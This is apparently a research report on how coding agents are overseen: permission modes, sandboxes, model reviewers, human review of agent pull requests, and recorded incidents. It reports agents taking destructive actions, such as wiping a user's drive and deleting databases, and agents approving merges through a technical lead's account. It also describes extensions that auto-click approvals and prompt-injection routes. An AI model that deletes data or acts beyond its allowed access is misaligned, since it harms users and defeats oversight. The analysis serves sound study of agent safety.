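In June 2026, GitHub added `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, a setting that lets companies block bypass mode, in which Copilot CLI and VS Code automatically skip permission prompts (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*). An administrator puts the setting in a repository that the company controls, and Copilot applies it to users licensed through the company's Business or Enterprise account.

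By early July, companies could also deliver Copilot settings through device-management software on Windows and macOS, or through a file on machines without such software. Later that month, GitHub extended managed settings to its Copilot app and cloud agent. In August, GitHub (2026) added company controls over agent permission modes in JetBrains editors.

VS Code administrators can also choose the starting level, require the sandbox and enforce manual approval for particular tools. Users can still switch from the starting level to any other level the company allows, so a company that wants everyone to use Manual has to block the other levels. Blocked levels remain visible in the menu but are disabled.

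VS Code can also run Claude and Codex agents, which have their own permission modes. VS Code disables both integrations when managed Copilot settings apply, to prevent those modes from bypassing a company's Copilot policy. Developers may still be able to run Claude Code or Codex outside VS Code, where the company would need the separate controls from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From Gemini CLI to Antigravity's presets

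Google's earlier command-line agent, Gemini CLI, had a `--yolo` option that bypassed permission prompts and a more limited `auto_edit` mode. In April 2026, saddlepaddle (2026) proposed using `auto_edit` in another program that launches coding agents, as a safer replacement for `--yolo`.

Google later moved Gemini CLI users to the command-line version of Antigravity, its platform for coding agents. Antigravity also comes as a code editor and as a desktop app for managing several agents. In *Antigravity CLI missing Gemini CLI features*, one of the users who had to move complained about losing the choice of modes, including auto-accept.

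Early versions of Antigravity asked users to choose a general policy during setup. *Google Antigravity*, a guide that draws on Google's tutorial, describes the recommended policy as "review-driven development", in which the agent asked before running terminal commands. Under "agent-driven development", it never asked. Users could also set separate policies for commands and for artifacts, such as the agent's plans. The options included requesting review, always proceeding and letting the agent decide.

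Letting the agent decide gives it more freedom than a separate model reviewer would. The model that chooses a command also judges whether it is safe, so one mistake can affect both decisions. A user's bug report, *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect* (2026), describes a `SafeToAutoRun` flag that the agent used to signal whether it considered its own command safe.

Antigravity's app and editor now have four presets, according to Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, an unofficial guide that summarises Google's documentation:

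| Preset | Sandbox | Terminal commands | MCP tools and web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request Review | Off | Ask about every command | Ask |
| Default | On | Run inside the sandbox, ask outside it | Ask |
| Auto (Preview) | On | Run inside the sandbox, send the rest to a separate agent | Ask |
| Turbo | Off | Run everything | Run |

The Default preset is close to Codex's standard setup. Turbo is a bypass mode that also gives the agent access to the whole file system, although users can still block particular actions with deny rules.

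The command-line tool asks for approval more often by default. According to a copy of its July release notes, *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.0*, the default mode now pauses before the agent writes to a file and shows the user each changed line. The tool also asks before running terminal commands. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows the tool with its sandbox off. Users who want fewer prompts can let sandboxed commands run automatically, an option Google added in version 1.0.1, according to a changelog hosted by Fedora Copr.

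Users control plan approval separately. They can review every plan, skip review or let the agent decide which plans are worth reviewing. As of version 1.3.2 of the command-line tool, `--dangerously-skip-permissions` no longer approves plans made in plan mode, so a user can review the plan and still let individual commands run without prompts.

In Antigravity, an allow rule that lets the agent read a website also lets sandboxed terminal commands connect to that site. A rule intended to let the agent read documentation might therefore also let a command send data to the same server.

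### Auto mode and the reported "Vetted" option

A secondary report based on unreleased code described an upcoming Antigravity option called "Vetted", in which a second model would judge tool calls. Google does not appear to have released an option with that name, but it has released Auto, which has a similar purpose. Auto came to the app as a preview on 12 October 2026 and to the command-line tool, also as a preview, two days later. Auto could be Vetted under a new name, but that is a guess.

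Auto's reviewer assesses only terminal commands that need to leave the sandbox. It allows those it considers safe and reversible, and sends irreversible or high-risk ones to the user. Edits inside the project can run without review, while MCP tools and web access need the user's approval unless an allow rule covers them.

Google updated the command-line reviewer the day after its release. The update allowed a project's own commands for formatting and checking code, and blocked commands that would upload sensitive data. It also fixed reviews that timed out without reaching a decision. Agentpedia, which reports these changes from Google's changelog, advises users to treat the reviewer as a filter that can fail.

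Business and enterprise accounts cannot use Auto. For companies that use Antigravity through Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* lists "Always proceed" as the default policy for terminal commands and shows the sandbox as disabled. If these defaults apply as written, agents run commands on developers' machines without a prompt or a sandbox until an administrator changes the settings. The documentation doesn't say how the policy interacts with developers' own settings, so it might instead only limit what developers may allow.

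By default, Google also denies these companies' agents access to files outside their working folders. That restriction may offer little protection if terminal commands run without a sandbox, because they can normally read any file the user can. Logging of prompts and responses is also off by default, so a company that wants those records for an incident has to turn it on beforehand.

### Extensions that click "accept"

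Many Antigravity users complained about prompts they had already tried to turn off. The user who filed the February bug report had selected "Always Proceed" and allowed every command, but still had to click Run each time. In *"Always run" permission ignored for terminal commands*, another user reported clicking "Always run" hundreds of times and still being prompted, even for identical commands in the same session.

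Users disagreed about the cause. According to the February report, Antigravity saved the setting but never used it when running commands. This was an inference from searches of the application's compressed code, and compression can hide or rename functions. A user in *Can AG build an auto accept for terminal commands?* instead blamed a missing step in the code that displays commands, and shared a patch. Google replied to the February report that its engineers were investigating.

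Other users installed extensions that clicked the approval buttons for them. One forum user listed 18 related extensions, the most popular of which, YoloMode, had 288,144 downloads by that user's count. The downloads total about 1.04 million, but the number of people who automated their approvals may be lower, since one person may have tried several extensions and some of those listed had other uses. The post also gives exactly 88,321 downloads for two differently named extensions, which suggests a copying error.

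The downloads are also weak evidence of approval fatigue, because many people may have installed an extension to make a broken setting work. Others may have had little need for prompts. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, x43 said that the agent was already running in a sandbox and that nothing bad could happen there. They wanted a way to allow everything permanently, or at least an "auto-classifier mode".

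The extensions could give an agent more permission than the user intended. According to Agentpedia, one called AutoAntigravity clicks "Always Allow" as well as "Run" and "Accept". That can create an approval that remains after the user removes the extension. AutoAntigravity also needs the user to start Antigravity with a remote debugging port open, while another extension, Supersmooth, alters the application's installed files. Both methods create openings for an attacker.

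The extensions did not always work, either. Users reported that an Antigravity update had broken some of them, and one user in *Allow list not respected at all* had tried "every auto accept plugin under the sun" without success. Agentpedia now advises most people to use Google's presets and allow rules instead. According to Supersmooth's own documentation, Google has fixed five of the six problems the tool was built to solve, leaving only the prompts for web addresses in the browser.

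## Cloud agents and approval at the pull request

The tools described so far mostly run on the user's own machine, where a bad command can do lasting damage. A *cloud agent* avoids much of that risk by working on a remote machine with its own copy of the project. Nobody approves its individual steps, but a person decides whether to merge the pull request it submits.

Cognition introduced an early cloud agent, Devin, in 2024. OpenAI's Codex cloud, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Google's Jules and Cursor's cloud agents followed in 2025. Agents were soon producing many pull requests; Codex alone created more than 400,000 in two months, according to *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026).

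### From an issue to a merged change

Suppose a project's date filter leaves out the last day of each month, and a user has opened a GitHub issue about it. With Copilot's cloud agent on its default settings, the fix would go roughly as follows.

1. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, assigns the issue to Copilot. The agent finds the faulty line, corrects it and adds a test. As *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes, it does this and opens the pull request autonomously.
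2. Before it finishes, the agent checks its code for security problems and gets a second opinion from Copilot code review, GitHub's automated reviewer. It tries to fix whatever they find.
3. The project's workflows, which are automated jobs such as running the tests, wait until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows".
4. A reviewer reads the change and approves it or asks for another attempt. If the project requires an approval, the person who gave Copilot the task can't supply it.
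5. Someone with permission to merge adds the change to the project.

The click in step 3 matters because workflows may hold passwords or have permission to change the repository, and the agent's code could gain the same access. The new test could, for example, read a deployment key and send it elsewhere. GitHub tells maintainers to inspect the changes before they click, especially changes to the files that define the workflows. Like other permission prompts, this one fails if people click without reading. Administrators can turn the prompt off, though GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

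The rule in step 4 stops one person from requesting a change and approving it alone, but such rules work only if agents have no access to people's accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where agents worked through the developers' own GitHub accounts. For more than a quarter of the changes merged into the main branch over two weeks, the only valid approval had been submitted by an agent using the technical lead's account. Manji, the technical lead, had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, but GitHub showed them all as ordinary approvals and nobody recorded which were which.

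### What isolation protects

Codex cloud runs each task in a container that OpenAI manages, with no access to the user's computer or unrelated data. If the agent deletes the wrong folder there, it destroys only a disposable copy. Users therefore have much less reason to approve each command, but secrets, network access and the code itself remain concerns.

A project may need passwords or access keys to install its packages, so OpenAI divides each Codex run into two phases. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work with the network off by default. If a project file contains a prompt injection, the agent that reads it has neither those secrets nor, by default, a network connection to send them over. The setup phase is more exposed, because a tampered package could run its install script while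 both the secrets and the network are available.

Users can turn on internet access for the agent, fully or only for chosen sites. The container still protects their computer, but a hostile web page could then mislead the agent into sending out the project's source code.

Isolation also doesn't stop flawed code, because the agent is supposed to send its code out of the container. A fix that corrects the date filter but lets one customer see another's records would still reach the pull request. Tests might catch the flaw, though the agent may have written some of them. If they miss it, the project depends on the reviewer to find it.

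### How often people review agents' pull requests

The largest public source of evidence is AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. Researchers mostly use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). These date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), and about 65% are from Codex. AIDev doesn't separate agents that worked autonomously from those a developer invoked, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), so the figures aren't only about cloud agents.

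*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of these pull requests. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Agents may not be the main reason for those figures. Duma and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests within the same projects and found that people had taken part in reviewing 30% of all the agents' pull requests and 31% of all the human ones. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human ones.

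Someone may also have reviewed a pull request without leaving a record. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no review comments, even if someone had read it and approved it without comment. A developer may also have read the change in the agent's own interface before opening the pull request. In the date filter example, a maintainer could check the corrected line and its test in a minute, merge them, and leave no record of the check.

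More recent figures come from Amplifying, which tracks agents' public activity on GitHub. Its *Autonomy* index found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests between 7 May and 5 June 2026, and for 54.5% of 268 between 16 July and 14 August. The pull requests came from projects the index classes as significant, but many of these may be small, because a project qualifies if an organisation owns it or it has at least 10 stars.

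| Agent | No human reviewer, May–June | No human reviewer, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 12.5% | 29.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 21.7% | 20.5% |
| Devin | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Jules | 62.5% | Withheld |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| ZCode | Not listed | 86.7% |
| All | 44.3% | 54.5% |

Even if both samples were random, each overall figure would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The mix of agents also changed. ZCode, which had the highest rate, appears only in the second period. If it supplied 30 of the 268 pull requests, the rate for the other agents would be about 50%, and much of the apparent rise would disappear. The rates for individual agents are based on even fewer cases, and some rose while others fell. Amplifying also examines at most 120 pull requests per agent, so an agent that opens a few hundred can count as much as one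 that opens many thousands.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend over an earlier period in a larger study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, which used the full pull request histories of a sample of public projects. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. This is better evidence of a trend than Amplifying's two small monthly samples, but the study's data end before those samples begin, so the trend may have reversed later.

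The studies also disagree about pull requests written by humans. Duma and colleagues found no visible human participation in 69% of them, while Agarwal and colleagues found no human review in 14%. The first figure includes unmerged pull requests and does not count silent approvals, and the two studies cover different projects. Differences in method can therefore change the result by far more than the 10 points between Amplifying's two periods.

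Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Under its rule for Copilot, GitHub treats the developer as the author. This seems better for catching a mistaken request, since the developer who made the mistake is unlikely to notice it in the result. But the developer didn't write the code, and may still spot a bug in it.

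Agents' pull requests are also merged faster. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) studied 391 Java projects and found a median time to merge of 0.6 hours (36 minutes) for agent-supported pull requests and 9.7 hours for human ones, although the agents' changes were larger. Thirty-six minutes is enough time to read a median change of 93 lines. The median project had only three people opening pull requests, so there may often have been no colleague to wait for.

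Some projects are stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five repositories where almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin. When someone other than the author had approved a pull request, the merge rate was about the same for agents (95%) and people (96%). Without that approval, 12% of the ag
pull requests were merged, compared with 61% of the human ones. Those human pull requests were usually merged by their own authors, while an agent that can't merge its own work has to wait for someone to take responsibility for it.

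### Whether reviewers become less careful

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for approval fatigue at the pull request. They followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

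Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because people who approved more also commented less. But reviewers comment largely to ask for changes, so better code from the agents would raise approvals and reduce comments even if people read just as carefully. The agents' makers updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) repeated the analysis and found that approvals still rose with experience after accounting for the date and the size of the change. It also looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of comments, but the median comment was only 11 words, too short for many of the measures to be useful.

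Other evidence suggests that people who do review AI-written code put considerable work into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one group of reviewers faces far more code, which is hard to observe in public projects. It studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Most AI use was through Cursor and Claude Code, and the company's own agents arrived only near the end of that period, so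 the study is evidence about reviewing AI-written code generally rather than about cloud agents.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

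The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing quickly. The table applies the percentages to every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, assuming the starting rates held then.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
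|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the increase fell far short of the growth in pull requests. Most of the additional pull requests received either a silent approval or no human review, and the number in the last row grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but these figures suggest that reviewers' time for detailed review didn't grow with the amount of code.

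The company relied on automated review to make up the difference. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some pull requests automatically. Among pull requests that people still reviewed, AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than comparable ones by the same developers.

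He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop.

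These measures can't show that quality held up. A merge rate partly reflects how strict reviewers are, and the company had changed who did the reviewing. A reversal happens only if somebody notices a problem and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. If the flawed date filter showed one customer's records to another, the flaw might go unnoticed for months and then need only a small patch. The study by He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages.

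Stable reversals also do not show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary. Automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the company may have skipped human review mainly for safe changes. Testing this would require randomly assigning similar pull requests to human or automated review and tracking the defects in each group.

The doubling is also an uncertain estimate of AI's effect. After accounting for company-wide changes in each month, He and colleagues put the gain associated with AI at 1.46 times, and some of their other methods gave lower estimates. The company had newer code than many companies and no limit on its AI spending, so they regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Whatever caused the increase, it strained reviewers, who had to deal with every pull request.

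### Automated review before merging

Automated reviewers take over part of the approval decision that cloud agents had left to people. GitHub has extended Copilot's role in this decision in stages. In September 2025, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) announced a separate repository rule that let projects adopt automatic reviews without adding merge requirements. On 20 July 2026, GitHub began requesting Copilot reviews automatically in projects that turned on another product, Code Quality. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) reversed the change on 7 August.

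Later that month, GitHub (2026) let Copilot automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including its own cloud agent. Copilot's comments and assessments were still advice for the person who decided. On 1 September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview in which Copilot can give an approval that counts towards the number a project requires. Administrators have to turn this on, and GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if anyone pushes new code afterwards.

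In a project that requires one approval, Copilot's could then be the only one. Claude Code's auto mode, by default, blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. An automated reviewer may well catch mistakes that a hurried person would miss, and it can read every line of all 310 pull requests in the table. But if the same or a similar model wrote the code, both may misinterpret the issue in the same way. A reviewer that accepts the agent's interpretation of "last day of the month" will also accept a test based on it.

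There is little evidence on how well automated reviewers replace people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* compared AIDev pull requests that had received only comments, with no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45.2% of those with only automated reviewers and 68.4% of those with only human ones. The paper concludes that automated reviewers should support people rather than replace them. But maintainers may choose to comment on pull requests they already want, which would produce the same gap even if both kinds of reviewer were equally good. The merge rates also do not measure how often reviewers miss flaws, since a reviewer that approved every flawed change could have a very high merge rate.

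## Commercial pressure and the order in which vendors moved

By November 2026, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, VS Code and Antigravity all offered a model reviewer, but only Claude Code and Cursor used one by default.

| Tool | Reviewer arrived | Default in November 2026 | What the reviewer sees | After a block | What administrators can lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 March 2026 (preview) | Auto mode in interactive sessions | User's messages, most tool calls, `CLAUDE.md`; no tool results | Agent tries another way; user is asked after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | Starting mode, deny rules, auto mode off |
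| Codex | 23 April 2026 | Sandbox; user answers requests to leave it | Shortened transcript with tool results; can look things up | Agent gets the reason; turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | Approval policy, who reviews, review policy, sandbox mode |
| Cursor | 29 May 2026 | Auto-review for new users | The call, current request, standing instructions; can open files | Agent tries another way or asks the user | Available modes, reviewer's instructions, sandbox network, reads outside the project |
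| VS Code | Between March and November 2026 | Manual | Unclear | User decides | Permission levels, sandbox, manual approval for chosen tools |
| Antigravity (app) | 12 October 2026 (preview) | Sandbox; user is asked outside it | Unclear | User decides | Command policy and sandbox; Auto is unavailable to business accounts |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Microsoft all warn that their reviewers make mistakes. The designs differ mainly in who is told first about a doubtful action. VS Code and Antigravity ask the user, but the tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor tell the agent, which can try something else while the user is asleep or busy. Telling the agent first therefore also produces the long uninterrupted runs that vendors advertise.

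The defaults partly follow from how each tool worked before. Claude Code used to require approval for every edit and command, so adding a reviewer removed many prompts. Codex and the Antigravity app already ran sandboxed commands without approval, so a reviewer had fewer prompts to remove. VS Code doesn't fit this pattern, since Manual still requires approval for risky commands and Microsoft has kept it as the default.

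Companies can also restrict these choices. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which employees can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change, but only until Codex next starts. According to *Codex CLI Guardian Approval* (2026), one requirement limits who may act as reviewer, so a company can require a human reviewer. In Cursor, a company may turn the reviewer off by accident, because Auto-review needs permission to use Claude 4.5 Haiku, its fallback model. Cursor warns that a team that blocks Haiku can lose the feature.

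### Signs of competition

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor released their reviewers within 66 days of each other. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default. OpenAI released the `--approve-for-me` option, which turns on its own reviewer, the same day (Vaughan, 7 August).

When Cursor launched its reviewer at no extra charge, Anthropic was still charging for the tokens its own reviewer used. Ten weeks later, Anthropic dropped that charge on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It may have been matching Cursor, but the same announcement also made auto mode the default, and customers would probably have objected to paying for a check they hadn't requested.

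In that announcement, Anthropic also published a test it had commissioned in which Codex resisted prompt injection less well than Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had updated Auto-review the week before, which could change the results. Anthropic was evidently competing with OpenAI for customers who care about safety as well as those who want fewer interruptions.

Some users compare products by how often they have to click to approve actions. The February bug report *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect*, filed by a user who wanted Antigravity to run commands without any approval, lists "Competitive disadvantage vs. Cursor" among the effects of the broken setting. This is one person's complaint, and it predates Cursor's reviewer by three months.

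The vendors' statements are mostly about productivity. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that "a personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission. Anthropic said auto mode made models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, more practical to leave running for hours. A company without rivals would have the same reason to remove permission prompts, because customers who pay by the token buy more when their agents work overnight. These statements are therefore evidence of commercial pressure, but not specifically of competition.

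Customers describe a similar demand in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's blog. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," he said. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, said employees no longer had to monitor their agents for hours. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and none of them mentions leaving for a rival. Nuro, at least, could probably have switched, because Claude Code was the most popular agentic coding tool there by March, which implies that its engineers also used others.

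### Competition or a common cause

Even without competition, the vendors might have released reviewers close together because their users tired of prompts at about the same time, or because models became reliable enough to do the job.

Some of the best evidence for a common cause comes from Nuro, which doesn't sell a coding agent and so had no rival product to match. Before Anthropic released auto mode, Zhou had started building his own version to solve the same problem the vendors faced. It sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine ones (about 90%) and passed sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He dropped the project when auto mode came out.

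OpenAI also seems to have begun work before it could have copied Anthropic's release. A code change called *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* already had the reviewer checking shell commands, file edits, network requests and MCP tools in a copy stored on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI announced the feature. Another change, from March, adjusted an earlier version of the reviewer. Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March, so OpenAI would have had at most a week to build that earlier version in response. OpenAI may still have hurried its launch after Anthropic's release.

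There is less evidence on reliability. OpenAI found that stronger models make better reviewers, so reviewers may have become practical only in 2026. Because OpenAI publishes its reviewer's default policy, outsiders could test this by giving that policy and the same labelled actions to models from 2025 and 2026, then comparing their miss and false-alarm rates. If a model from mid-2025 did nearly as well as the 2026 models, vendors probably hadn't been waiting for more reliable reviewers.

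If approval fatigue drove the change, the tools that asked for approval most often should have added reviewers first. Claude Code asked often and was first, but Codex followed only a month later, even though its sandbox had already removed most prompts. To show that competition mattered, researchers would need internal schedules or launch reviews showing that a company moved a launch date earlier, or accepted a higher miss rate, because of a rival's release.

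OpenAI kept the user as the default reviewer after Anthropic's August announcement, which is some evidence that vendors were not simply racing each other. Competition probably influenced prices and marketing, and perhaps how quickly Anthropic and Cursor changed their defaults. There is a much weaker case that it led these companies to build reviewers in the first place.

### What the sales figures show

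Anthropic says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Vorwerck gives no method for this figure, and a large increase is unsurprising because auto mode is meant to remove interruptions. Bypass mode would presumably run even longer between them. A customer can learn from the figure how long an agent can run unattended, but not how much useful work it does in that time or how much of that work needs redoing.

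Anthropic's other claim, that auto mode users among Team and Enterprise adopters "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests), is closer to what employers want to know. Anthropic doesn't say how many users it compared, over what period, or whether it adjusted for their earlier productivity. Auto mode was still optional when Anthropic published the figure, so its users had chosen it.

Suppose developers who choose auto mode were already opening 12 pull requests a month while their colleagues opened 10. If auto mode raises their output to 12.5, they now open 25% more than their colleagues, but the feature has increased their output by only about 4%. Heavy users have more reason to turn it on. Zhou, for example, often runs three or four sessions at once, and answering prompts in all of them would be more tiresome than in one.

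Broader research on AI coding tools has found this kind of selection. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), a study for the code analytics vendor GitClear, examined 2,172 developer-weeks of data from users of Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. LeadDev's *AI doesn't create great developers, it amplifies them* (2026) reports the study's finding that those who got the most from the tools "were top performers all along".

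Selection bias can also hide a benefit of AI tools. The research organisation METR had earlier found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20%. It began a larger experiment in August 2025, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that its new data were unreliable and probably understated the speedup, since the developers who declined may have been those whom AI helped most.

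Anthropic could test its claim without asking anyone to give up AI by randomly choosing which new customers start in auto mode. The staggered rollout also allows a rougher test, because Team customers got the new default on 14 August and Enterprise customers got it in late September. If auto mode raises output, pull requests should have risen on Team plans relative to Enterprise plans during those six weeks, including among developers who had never shown interest in the feature.

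### More code, but fewer extra releases

Even a real increase of 25% in pull requests wouldn't mean 25% more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools: code completion, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone and submit pull requests. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that hidden AI use wouldn't distort the comparison.

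After adopting all three kinds of tool, developers produced the following multiples of what they would otherwise have produced:

| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. These figures are not fully comparable, because only the first includes the newest agents, which work alone. Eastwood explains in the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

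Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. An elasticity of zero would mean extra code is useless without extra human effort, while a value above 1 would mean code can largely replace that effort.

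In the model, if one stage produces *A* times as much and human effort at the next stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of (θ*A*⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous stage's output. If θ is one half at every stage, 25% more pull requests lead to about 10% more output at the project stage and 4% more at the release stage. Even an unlimited supply of pull requests would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. One half is an illustrative value, but with an elasticity this low, any θ below 1 limits the gain.

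Permission prompts mostly slow the early stages, where the gains are already largest. Removing the prompts will do little for releases if the extra pull requests wait for a reviewer. At the company studied by He and colleagues, human review didn't keep up when developers doubled their pull requests.

The model may underestimate the benefit, though, because it keeps human effort fixed. Developers who no longer answer prompts could use the time to review code, which would ease the bottleneck, or to start more agents, which would make it worse. Demirer and colleagues don't compare agents with and without prompts, so their results can't show which happens more often.

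Their evidence has other limits. Developers may adopt an agent just as they start a busy project, which would make the agent look more effective than it is. The researchers reduced this problem by matching on activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on non-AI tools, but they couldn't assign the tools at random. They also relied mainly on public projects and app stores, which leaves out most internal company software, and that is probably much of what Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers write.

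In the four app marketplaces studied, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

### Pressure from lawyers, security teams and users

Corporate caution makes companies less willing to allow bypass mode, but it can help vendors sell model reviewers, which give security teams an option they can approve. According to Vorwerck, Nuro's engineers hated permission prompts, but letting agents skip them entirely was too dangerous for the company to sanction on legal and security grounds. Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, adopted auto mode partly because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode.

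Caution also slowed the change in defaults. Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators extra time and initially left auto mode off by default in its desktop app.

Customers have added their own limits. Nuro's engineers use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto said that "you're still responsible for what happens," and he switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on production infrastructure.

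Kunsman was describing his own sense of duty, but the vendors' warnings about their reviewers support the same conclusion. If customers bear the cost when an agent deletes a database, the vendor mainly loses sales and reputation, which restrains it less than having to pay for the damage would. Contracts or court decisions could shift more of that cost to vendors.

Users can also resist. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a Cursor user reported that his setting had kept changing from Allowlist to Auto-review since 30 June, and that a command run without his approval had deleted a database. The report is unconfirmed, and he didn't know the cause, which may be the pre-ticked box that Boudreaux complained about.

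### When safety and sales conflict

The vendors argue that fewer prompts make users safer. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated users turn on Full Access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. This is a good argument for giving those users a reviewer, and Gusto's experience supports it. But the argument also suits the vendors commercially, so it is weak evidence of whether safety or commercial gain matters more to them. Decisions that help one at the expense of the other are better evidence.

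Some of Anthropic's decisions favour safety. Auto mode suspends a user's broadest allow rules, so commands the user had arranged to run freely may now be blocked. Other decisions are harder to explain on safety grounds. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. That allows longer runs, but a question such as "Which branches do you mean?" can prevent a harmful mistake that the reviewer might miss. Cursor's pre-ticked box moved people out of Allowlist, a stricter setting they had chosen for themselves.

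## Harm recorded when nobody approved each step

Since mid-2025, coding agents have wiped a user's drive, two companies' databases and, reportedly, an environment behind one of Amazon's cloud services. Attackers have also tried at least twice to use agents against the people who had installed them. In most of these cases nobody approved the harmful step, but the lack of approval was rarely the only cause, because the agent or the attacker also had access it should not have had.

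### A photographer's drive

In November 2025, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece was using Antigravity to build a program that would sort his photos into folders by rating. He had chosen Turbo mode, so commands ran without his approval. The agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files, but targeted his whole D: drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him only as Tassos M.

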